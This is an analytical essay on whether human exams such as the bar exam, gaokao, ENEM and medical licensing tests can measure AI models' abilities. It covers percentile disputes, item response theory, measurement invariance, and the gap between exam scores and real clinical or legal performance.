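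The journalists who tested AI services on the November 2026 CSAT gave them whole papers, and some services got full marks. This suggests that a school exam no longer overloads the best systems. But a service may split a paper into separate tasks internally, and none of the journalists mentioned a fixed token budget.

A better test would give a model the same new paper twice, once as separate questions and once as a whole, with the same total number of tokens. Repeating the whole paper with the questions in different orders, as in Brazil's booklets, would show whether accuracy falls towards the end. The researchers would also need to publish the number of unanswered questions, because a model that runs out of tokens and one that makes mistakes can get the same mark.

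## Can a model be placed on a scale built for human candidates?

A table of human results shows where a model's mark ranks, but the rank depends heavily on which candidates the table covers. In the best-known case, the same bar exam score put GPT-4 ahead of about 90% of one group and 45% of another. Equal marks are also doubtful evidence of equal ability, because models often lose marks on different questions from people. Researchers have methods for testing this, but on many exams the strongest models now make too few mistakes for them to work.

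### Scaled scores and percentile ranks

A candidate's raw mark is the total the examiners award. Because some exam papers are harder than others, many exam authorities convert raw marks into scaled scores, and a given scaled score should represent the same standard on every paper. A percentile rank is the share of a cohort with a lower score.

The Uniform Bar Exam has 400 points, with 200 for multiple-choice questions, 120 for six essays and 80 for two practical writing tasks. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave GPT-4 all three parts. It got 75.7% of the 200 multiple-choice questions right, which converts to 157 points, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks.

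In the official procedure, examiners scale the written marks to the multiple-choice scores, so that both halves of the exam have about the same average and spread. In simplified form, let *x* be a candidate's written mark, *m* and *s* the mean and standard deviation of everyone's written marks, and *M* and *S* the same figures for the multiple-choice scores. Then

scaled written score = *M* + *S* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

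A candidate's written score therefore depends on how well everyone else wrote. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official marking. They instead took 4.2/6 of the maximum for each part, which gave 84 points for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. By the same method, a 4, which is generally a pass, becomes 133 out of 200. That is close to 135, half of the most common pass mark, so the method is probably fairly accurate for a mark like GPT-4's. The total of 297 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, which ranges from 260 to 273.

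A percentile rank also depends on the cohort chosen for comparison. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026), a study of university programming exams, compares separate papers for domestic and international students in autumn 2021. Most of the questions were the same, but the average pass rate was 69.0% on one paper and 37.7% on the other. The same middling mark from a model would rank much higher against the weaker group.

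### The dispute over GPT-4's percentile

OpenAI gave no source for its 2023 claim that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez tried to trace the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until 2019. An early draft of Katz and colleagues' paper mentioned such a chart in a footnote. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), GPT-4 was compared with the people who took the Illinois exam in February 2019.

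February candidates are an unusual group, because most of them have already failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and only 284 were taking it for the first time. On the Illinois charts, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's reported score, 298, with several other groups:

| Cohort | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
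|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had no published distribution for the last two groups and had to estimate one. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal curve, took their average from official figures (287.6), and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below 298, and 31% score below the usual pass mark of 270. Leaving out everyone who failed gives

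(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45,

or the 45th percentile. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th, which in Martínez's own table belongs to a score of 300.)

The 15th percentile figure for written work is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written part, but some of those people passed the exam by doing well on the multiple-choice questions. If scores on the two halves of the exam had a correlation of 0.7, for example, GPT-4's 140 points would be near the 20th percentile under otherwise similar assumptions.

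The written score of 140 points is uncertain too. Two members of Katz and colleagues' team, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the answers and compared them with good answers from real candidates, but nobody outside the exam authority knew the exact marks those had received. Martínez objects that the two markers did not report using an official rubric or having training as bar examiners, and that they knew a model had written the answers. Other lawyers who saw unlabelled samples gave equal or higher marks, but they presumably had no rubric either. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that part. It would still pass the exam comfortably.

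A model's percentile also depends on the prompt. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions with only an instruction to answer, and it got 70.9% right. With sample questions and more context, it got 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, these scores are at about the 64th and 87th percentiles. Many candidates score in this range, so a gain of less than nine percentage points moved GPT-4 past nearly a quarter of all first-time candidates.

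Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Those would be reasons to expect a somewhat higher rank in any cohort, but they don't address the large number of repeat candidates in February. Both sides agreed that the lack of published distributions makes any conversion uncertain. In the final version of the paper, Katz and colleagues compare the score with the states' pass marks, which doesn't require a cohort.

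GPT-4 is long out of date, so its exact rank no longer matters much. The 90th percentile was roughly correct for the February group, but it was a mistake to present it as a rank among "test takers" in general, which most readers would take to mean ordinary law graduates. Even a comparison with people who passed is a poor guide to how much law they knew, since, as Martínez points out, they had no professional reason to aim far above the pass mark.

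### Equal totals and different answers

Scaled scores and percentile ranks mostly compare totals. For a human candidate, the total also gives a fair idea of which questions were right, because people usually get most of the easy ones and few of the hard ones. The Rasch model expresses this as a formula. If *θ* is a candidate's ability and *b* is a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

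*P* = e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*)).

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, in units called logits. When they are equal, the candidate has a 50% chance.

Suppose a paper has five easy questions with a difficulty of −2 and five hard ones with a difficulty of 2. A candidate with an ability of 0 has an 88% chance on each easy question and a 12% chance on each hard one, and so can expect a total of 5. The formula also predicts how all the candidates with a total of exactly 5 got there:

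| Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Share of candidates with a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 or fewer | 3 or more | 0.04% |

These shares are the same whatever the candidates' ability, so under the Rasch model, the pattern of right and wrong answers adds no information about ability once the total is known. This holds only for candidates whose answers follow the formula. A language model that got three easy questions and two hard ones right would receive the same ability estimate as everyone else with 5 marks, although only about one in 45 candidates with that total has that pattern.

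Measures of person fit identify such candidates. One of them, infit, compares the actual answers (*x* = 1 if right, 0 if wrong) with the predicted chances:

infit = Σ(*x* − *P*)² / Σ*P*(1 − *P*).

An infit near 1 is ordinary. A high value means the answers are more erratic than the formula predicts, and a low value means they are too predictable. The pattern of three easy and two hard questions has an infit of about 3.

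Some exam authorities use more elaborate formulas in which the pattern does affect the ability estimate. For Brazil's ENEM, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, give

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates and *c* is the chance of guessing right. With this formula, a right answer to a hard question counts for less if the candidate's other answers suggest that it was a guess. For example, with *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, the equation for estimating ability gives a right answer a weight of 0.97 on the easy questions above and 0.40 on the hard ones, for a candidate with an ability of 0. That is sensible for pupils. But if a language model solved the hard questions by sound reasoning and misread some easy ones, the formula would treat its best answers as probable luck, and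 its scaled score would be too low.

### Scores and difficulty on the gaokao

Lei and colleagues used the Rasch model to examine the results of GAOKAO-Eval, their 2024 gaokao test. Contamination is unlikely to explain what they found, because the models came out before the exam. Deliberate strictness is also an unlikely explanation, since the examiners didn't know that AI had written the answers.

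The models' marks hardly followed the difficulty ratings. On some exam papers, the models did about as well on the last question as on the first, although the last was much harder. The best-fitting Rasch curve had an *R*² of −0.22, which means it predicted the marks worse than using the average mark for every question would. The models' marks also varied widely between questions with similar ratings. Lei and colleagues conclude that high marks don't show human-like ability.

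The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the difficulty ratings came from human annotators and AI models, not from candidates' results. The researchers combined the annotators' ratings with the models' judgements using an Elo system, which turns comparisons between pairs of questions into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. They also didn't check how well real students' marks would fit these ratings. Those marks might fit badly too, especially if the rating scale doesn't match the one that the Rasch formula requires. The Vietnamese study described earlier avoids this problem because it used candidates' actual marks. It also found almost no relation between what was hard for pupils and what was hard for models, though it compared whole papers instead of single questions.

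Lei and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of tokens that OpenAI's o1 spent reasoning about each question. This raised the *R*² to 0.10, which is still a poor fit. The result suggests that difficulty for models differs from difficulty for humans, and that the length of o1's reasoning captures only a little of what makes a question difficult for models.

The study's claim that examiners found AI answers unusually hard to mark needs similar caution. At least three teachers reviewed each answer, and Lei and colleagues report high inconsistency in over 32% of cases, with up to 41% in politics. Their measure counts marks more than one standard deviation from the average, but about 32% of values in any normal distribution are that far away, however closely the examiners agree. The published formula also pools all of a model's marks in a subject, so differences between questions may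 count as disagreement between examiners. The researchers may well be right, but to show it they would need to apply the same measure to students' answers.

### Answer patterns on Brazil's ENEM

A wrong answer is informative too, because people who misunderstand a question in the same way tend to choose the same wrong option. Brazil publishes every ENEM candidate's answers without names, along with a questionnaire about family background. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used these data to compare three models with eight groups of candidates, from the poorest to the richest.

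The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a Brazilian model trained on Portuguese text. They answered 184 questions from the 2022 exam, in a version for visually impaired candidates that describes the pictures in words. The two GPT models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out their working. The researchers recorded the probability of each of the five options for the GPT models and collected 100 answers to every question for MariTalk.

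GPT-4 got 93% right in humanities, 84% in languages and 71% in natural sciences, but only 23% in mathematics, where blind guessing would get 20%. The ban on writing out working probably explains much of the mathematics result.

In every subject except mathematics, the models' answers were closest to those of richer candidates. Richer candidates also got more questions right, so the similarity could have come from accuracy or from the models reflecting how privileged pupils think. To separate the two explanations, Locatelli and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to choose the same options as each candidate. The candidate's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in this overlap, and adding family background explained no more. The researchers conclude that the models' answers don't represent any group of Brazilian students.

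Much of that result follows from arithmetic. If a model is right with probability *a* and a candidate with probability *h*, independently, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong options, they choose the same option with probability

*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)/4.

The share of questions on which GPT-4 and a candidate choose the same answer rises in a straight line with the candidate's accuracy, even if the two have nothing in common except some right answers. GPT-4 got about 68% right overall, which would give a slope of 0.60 in that case. The slope in the data was 0.75, so GPT-4 and the candidates probably did tend to get the same questions right. A better test of similar thinking would count how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

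The human accuracy figures in the study also look wrong. They put the poorest group at 47% correct, whereas Reyes found an average of 34.3% for all ENEM candidates. Every subject figure also matches a whole number of questions once the extra decimals are cut off, such as 34 out of 50 in languages, which would be very unlikely for averages over many thousands of people. The figures are probably the share of questions on which the group's most popular answer was correct. A group's most popular answer is right much more often than a typical member's answer, so comparing these figures with the models' accuracy would make the models look weaker than they were.

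GPT-3.5 had the most human-like distribution of answers, even in subjects where it was the least accurate. This seems to be because it was less certain. It gave its top option an average probability of 75%, compared with 90% for GPT-4, and human candidates rarely all choose the same answer. But one model's uncertainty is different from disagreement among many people, since each person in a divided group may be sure of their answer.

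A simple program that looked only at which words an essay contained identified its source, human or one of the three models, 98% of the time, though a distinctive vocabulary doesn't make an essay better or worse. The human sample was small, with 27 essays that had received full marks and 34 from a study website.

### Evidence from newer models

Few researchers have compared current models with people question by question. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) did so using a new 21-question physics test on relativity in classical mechanics, which 267 first-year students also took. GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 differed most from the students on five questions, and they also differed most from each other on those five. There may therefore be no single "model" pattern of difficulty to compare with the human one.

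*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes how to test whether a model's responses follow a human-like pattern, using question difficulties estimated from people's answers. Researchers can check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability on questions that people find easier. They can also treat the model as one candidate with a fixed ability and compare its probabilities with those predicted by a formula like the Rasch model. Song and Hong (2026) report in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* that the study covered 18 models and found them overconfident.

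Song and Hong's study found that a model's answers were too predictable. They used the results of 6,245 South Korean adults to put 14 questions about digital skills on a Rasch scale. They then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 invented people with a matching mix of ages, regions and education. Infit, which is low when answers vary less than the scale predicts, was below 0.70 for 12 of the 14 questions. People gave themselves the lowest rating in 14% to 22% of answers, but the model did so in at most 0.3%. The model was playing people rating their own skills, so the result may not apply to a model trying to score well on an exam.

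Models are also unreliable judges of what people find hard. Brant and colleagues asked ten models to estimate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions and compared the estimates with official values from candidates' results. The best models put the questions in roughly the right order, but the models consistently underestimated the difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a similar gap between ranking questions and estimating their difficulty values in other research. It gives an example with a typical error of 1.90 logits for questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. Giving every question the average difficulty would normally produce a smaller error. These findings are another reason to doubt GAOKAO-Eval's difficulty ratings, which relied partly on models' judgements.

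### Measurement invariance

The condition for interpreting a score in the same way in two groups is measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. If *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the ability that the test should measure and *g* for the group, then

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* is the distribution of answers. Once a candidate's ability is known, the candidate's group should give no further information about the answers. The groups can still differ in average ability. An exam on which models do better than people can satisfy the condition, and so can one on which they do worse.

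Researchers can test one question at a time for differential item functioning, which means that members of two groups with equal ability have different chances of getting the question right. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) uses a common method, logistic regression. Applied to people (*g* = 0) and models (*g* = 1), the equation would be

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*θ* + *β*₂*g*.

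If *β*₂ is clearly different from zero, the question works differently in the two groups. With a value of −1, for instance, a model could have a 50% chance of answering correctly when a person of the same ability has a 73% chance. The ability estimate has to come from other questions, called anchors, that the researchers believe are equally hard for both groups.

The method fails when one group gives almost identical answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* compared stronger and weaker students. For one question, the estimated difference was 76.6, which would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 10³³. An estimate that large usually means nearly everyone in one group got the question right.

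Factor analysis tests all the questions together. It represents the score on question *i* as

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *λ*ᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the ability, *α*ᵢ is the expected score when *ξ* is zero, and *ε*ᵢ is random variation. Researchers estimate these values separately for each group and check whether they match. If only the loadings match, the questions measure the same thing in both groups, but a model and a person of equal ability could still get different marks.

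Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality test, which measures traits instead of ability. The statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the test's 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them in every run. They acknowledge that treating repeated runs of one model as a population is debatable.

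Invariance can fail even when no people are involved. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested language models on the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, worked differently from their English versions, as did 32% of those in MMLU. Averaged over both benchmarks, the change in difficulty was enough to change the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had current models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in place of particular people. In five comparisons between pairs of models, such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, 17 to 22 items had different loadings.

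None of these studies tested a complete human exam against its own candidates. Such a test would need a sample of models, and it isn't obvious which models to include. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of these are versions of the same few originals and would tend to make the same mistakes. If a very strong model gets full marks in every run, its scores have no variation to analyse, so researchers can't show whether the exam measures the same ability in that model as in people.

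### What a failed test rules out

If invariance fails, the same mark is no longer evidence of the same ability. A score at the 62nd percentile of first-time bar candidates would then not show that a model knows as much law as a person at that percentile, or has the same gaps. A model may understand a subject better than pupils with the same total if it loses easy marks by misreading graphs, or less well if it has learned the question format. Sühr and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, but their argument is about what the scores mean and doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

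If the marking was fair, the model's answers were worth 298 points. If Martínez's estimate is right, 62% of first-time candidates would score lower. Someone who only needs answers to questions like those on the exam can use that result without assuming anything about human ability.

The test may also fail for only a few questions. If a model and the candidates differ on, say, six graph questions in a 46-question paper, researchers could compare them on the other 40. That comparison would be fairer, but it would not cover the whole syllabus, and the official pass mark and percentile table would not apply.

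## Does a high exam score show what a model can do outside the exam?

A high exam score is good evidence that a model will answer similar questions correctly, but by itself it is weak evidence that the model will do a job well. Most of the research comes from medicine. In one medical study, the AI systems that did best on exam questions also did best on a test based on real clinical queries. In another, exam scores did not predict how little models would help members of the public. No study seems to have tested whether whole exams predict performance outside the exam better than pools of separate questions.

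### The steps from an answer to a claim

Michael Kane, a leading theorist of educational testing, holds that researchers validate a claim based on a score, not the test itself. The claim depends on a chain of inferences, and it fails if any one of them does. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the subject, lists the kinds of evidence each inference needs. For an exam, the chain looks like this:

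| Inference | What it assumes | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The score captures what matters in the answers | Well-tested wording, trained examiners |
| Generalisation: from the score to the syllabus | Another sample of questions would give a similar score | A blueprint, enough questions, examiners who agree |
| Extrapolation: from the syllabus to performance elsewhere | People who do well on the syllabus also do well in real life | Realistic tasks, a link between scores and later work |

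Kane adds a final inference, from expected performance to a decision such as granting a licence. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the exam answers.

Researchers have studied what exam scores predict for medical students and doctors. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. Swanson and colleagues (1996) examined whether medical students' results on exam questions predicted their later results on similar ones (generalisation). Norcini and colleagues (2014) examined how scores on the US medical licensing exam related to doctors' long-term professional success (extrapolation). Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for a language model.

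Scoring is the easiest inference to carry over to models, because a fixed answer key works as well for a model's multiple-choice answers as for a student's. The inference is harder to defend for written work, such as GPT-4's bar exam essays, which two lawyers marked without following the official procedure.

Generalisation is less secure. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, and random error averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that much of a model's error is systematic. They write the score on question *i* as

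score = *θ*ᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + *ε*ᵢ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's true score on the question, *s* is the effect of the wording, *r* the effect of technical settings, *g* the effect of context such as instructions, and *ε*ᵢ random error. A longer exam reduces only the random part. A change of prompt moved GPT-4's score on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions by almost nine percentage points, for example, and ten times as many questions would not have shown which of the two scores to expect in a law office.

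The weakest step in interpreting an exam score is extrapolating from it to performance outside the exam. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* lists skills that a written medical exam barely tests, including taking a history, examining a patient, communicating uncertainty and making decisions with incomplete information. The exam can concentrate on knowledge because medical graduates have practised these skills under supervision, but a model with the same score has not had that training.

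*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) compares licensing exam questions, assumption by assumption, with clinicians' use of a model while treating real hospital patients, a setting that Hager and colleagues studied in 2024. Every exam question contains all the information needed to answer it. In a hospital, a clinician starts with only some of the facts, orders tests and goes back to the model several times. The exam also measures correct answers, while hospital work requires correct diagnoses and correct readings of laboratory tests. The exam therefore would not show whether a model that is excellent at using complete information is poor at noticing what is missing.

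### The case for standardised tests

The best-known defence of exams as AI tests comes from two leaders of the institute that built Aristo, the science question-answering system. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued that standardised tests should be a central part of a larger set of tests. In their view, an intelligent machine should at least be able to answer varied and complex questions, use common sense and world knowledge, and acquire new knowledge on a large scale. Exams test much of this, are easy to measure and understand, and include questions that range from very easy to very hard.

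One example is the question of which surface is best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. A program that relies on which words often occur together answers incorrectly, because "grass" often appears near "race" and "sand" near "surface". A reliable answer requires knowing that skaters need a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

Clark and Etzioni were partly replying to Davis's *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014). Davis mainly objected that examiners test what people find difficult and leave out what "any fool knows". They don't ask whether a watermelon will fit into a sandwich bag if you fold it, because every candidate would get it right. In a practice paper for the SAT physics test, Davis found that only eight of 75 questions drew on real-world knowledge, mostly in very minor ways. Clark and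 Etzioni answered that exam questions often require common sense, even if they don't test it directly.

Both papers discuss a question from a New York science exam in which a student notices that a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The official explanation is that the smooth road has less friction. Clark and Etzioni use it as an example of a question that requires comparing two situations. Davis points out that the official explanation is wrong, because a bicycle wheel rolls without sliding. Once there is enough friction to stop the wheel slipping, more should hardly matter. A candidate who knew more physics could lose the mark, while one who had learned what examiners expect would get it. This makes it hard to tell which kind of knowledge produced a correct answer.

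Aristo's later success did not settle the argument. In 2016, Clark and Etzioni expected high marks to require major advances in modelling and reasoning, and wrote that it would be startling if existing data-driven techniques were enough. A few years later, *From F to A on the New York Regents Science Exams*, by Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, reported that Aristo had mastered eighth-grade multiple-choice science using modern language-processing methods. Current models can presumably handle Davis's watermelon example too, but his objection still applies to anything that professional exams leave out because every qualified candidate can do it.

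Another advantage of exams, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that the people testing the model don't write the questions. Clark and Etzioni warn that researchers who write their own common-sense questions may build in their own idea of common sense. Davis agrees that this is a legitimate worry, but expects this bias to distort results less than using tests written for people would. The worry seems more serious when a company tests its own product.

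Exams also come with documented human results. Davis sees little value in these results because an AI program can be superhuman one moment and confused the next, and so has no "mental age" to compare with a person's.

He regards public understanding as a serious advantage, though a risky one. In 2013, a paper claimed that an AI system had reached the verbal IQ of a four-year-old, and one headline called AI "as smart as a 4-year-old", but the system could not chat or make up a story. Clark and Etzioni, by contrast, ask whether a computer that passed standardised tests would be intelligent, and answer "not necessarily".

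### Human traits and useful work

Sühr and colleagues call it an ontological error to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait such as intelligence. They compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died.

They give two reasons why a high exam score may not show what a model can do outside the exam. Test developers choose and calibrate questions for a defined group of people. The SAT, for example, is for older teenagers and would be unsuitable for young children. The trait an exam measures may also not exist in a model, or may take a different form.

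They also complain that many studies claim to find a trait but could hardly have shown that it was absent. A personality test scores some statements in reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 4 gets a 4 on an ordinary statement and a 2 on a reversed one, for an average of 3. Average human scores in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look human without having any personality. Exams are less vulnerable to this problem. A fixed string of answers earned at most 24% of the marks on the Vietnamese exams, so a model cannot reach 95% on them by repeating a pattern.

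A model can lack a human trait and still do useful work. A pocket calculator doesn't understand numbers as a child does, but it would get full marks on an addition test, and a shopkeeper can rely on it to add up bills. A child with full marks could probably also explain why the order of the numbers makes no difference, or notice that a bill of $4,000 for groceries must be wrong. We can't predict either from the calculator's score. A language model probably resembles the calculator on some tasks and the child on others, so researchers have to test which it resembles on a given task.

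*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) applies Kane's approach cautiously for this reason, and presents its scores as evidence of observed performance, not of underlying competence. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can help rank models. In image recognition, for example, models' accuracy changed when researchers built new versions of a test, but their ranking stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues think such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so they doubt that a comparison between a model and a group of people on one task will hold on another.

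Their example of the harm from misreading scores is less convincing. They argue that testing models on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers sanctioned by a federal judge in Wyoming for citing cases invented by AI. The lawyers clearly trusted the system too much, but nothing in the example connects their trust to a bar exam score.

In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test. Subject knowledge is also what language models are best at. If so, an exam score will overestimate a model's usefulness compared with that of a person with the same score.

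They add that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Training on old exam questions could therefore raise a model's score on a new exam without making it any better at practising law. Using a newly written exam rules out memorised answers but not this effect.

The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* adds that the Uniform Bar Exam isn't based on any one state's law, so a model that scores well may not do as well on the law a client needs. In the article, Martínez takes GPT-4's weaker essays as a sign that models struggle with tasks closer to lawyers' daily work. That is plausible, but writing an essay for an examiner still differs from advising a client.

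In their 2023 critique, Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that models could get by with much shallower reasoning than human candidates because they had seen so many similar questions. This is hard to reconcile with full marks on the new proof problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their practical advice has held up better. They wanted researchers to study professionals who use AI at work instead of comparing models with professionals on exams.

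### What it means for a score to predict

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its high reasoning score. Before relying on the score, one should check that models with higher scores are better at filling in tax forms.

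A score can predict the order of the models without predicting how well any of them will do. Take three invented models:

| | Exam score | Hospital cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% |
| Model C | 85% | 40% |

The correlation is perfect, so a hospital that has decided to buy one of the three models should choose Model A. But a hospital that expects 95% of its cases to go well because of the exam score will find that far fewer do. Much of the disagreement about exams comes from confusing the use of scores to rank models with their use to predict success rates.

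Alaa and colleagues describe a direct test for medicine. Researchers would match the short case descriptions in MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with records of real patients who had the same conditions. They would then check whether a model's accuracy on the questions correlated with its accuracy on the matching patients. Alaa and colleagues ran proof-of-concept experiments with real clinical data and report significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

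### Medical questions and clinical tasks

Specialists increasingly regard exam questions as only a first check. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes them as an early signal that measures factual recall more than practical usefulness. It also notes that the questions often cover a single moment, while clinical work involves many steps.

In *MLB*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 22 sets of Chinese medical questions and tasks. Most of the researchers work at the technology company Ant Group. Kimi-K2-Instruct, the best model overall, scored 87.8% on understanding medical records but only 61.3% on tasks involving patients, such as explaining a laboratory report or recommending a hospital department. The researchers call this a critical gap between models' abilities and clinical use.

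The 26-point difference is poor evidence of a gap between exams and practice. The patient tasks are multiple-choice questions that AI models wrote and physicians reviewed. The record tasks require a model to extract facts or standardise medical terms, and the researchers scored them with a measure that combines missed items and false ones, so the two percentages are on different scales. The record tasks also resemble an exam less, yet they have the higher score. The results do show that one medical score can hide large differences between tasks, just as one overall school score can hide differences between subjects.

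*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) separates the levels more clearly, testing knowledge of clinical guidelines, then the use of that knowledge in standard cases, and finally its use in cases built from real laboratory records. The results vary by level, and the paper warns against treating any of them as proof of clinical effectiveness. It also cites systematic reviews that found few evaluations based on real patient care and a gap between results on knowledge exams and practical tasks.

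Exam results sometimes agree with results from more practical tests. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, against two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The test had three parts: 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench items based on health conversations, and 100 real clinical queries. Twelve practising clinicians judged the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. The general models outperformed the clinical tools in all three parts.

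Choosing between the two groups by MedQA score alone would also have identified the better group for the real queries. But this is a small test of prediction, because the same three of the five systems would come out on top about one time in ten even if the two rankings were unrelated. The clinicians also judged written answers rather than patient outcomes. *An evidence-traceable benchmark* notes that other researchers have questioned a similar conclusion because the benchmarks were too limited in scope.

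In the Polish legal exam described earlier, GPT-4.1 got most of the multiple-choice questions right, but the examining committee failed its draft judgment. Drafting a judgment is close to the work successful candidates go on to do, but three drafts by older models are only weak evidence of how well models can do it.

### When members of the public use a model

The strongest evidence that exam scores can mislead comes from a randomised experiment with 1,298 people, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as seeking urgent care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could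 use any other source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants were assigned at random, so this result is unlikely to be due to less capable people choosing to use a model.

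The table shows two separate failures. Even without a user, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, although Bean and colleagues report that models by then had nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Knowing what a patient probably has is evidently a different skill from knowing how urgently the patient needs help, and an exam score can be a poor guide to the second.

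The other failure appeared only when people took part. For a model to help a user identify a condition, the user must supply enough information, the model must name the right condition, and the user must accept the suggestion. If a model with enough information names the right condition 94.9% of the time, as the models did alone, then users succeeded at both of their steps in at most 0.345/0.949, or about 36%, of cases. The true figure is probably lower, since some participants must have identified a condition without the model's help. An exam question skips the user's steps because the examiner supplies all the facts and marks the answer directly.

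Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. Simulated patients do converse with the model, but presumably they describe symptoms more completely or follow advice more readily than real people do.

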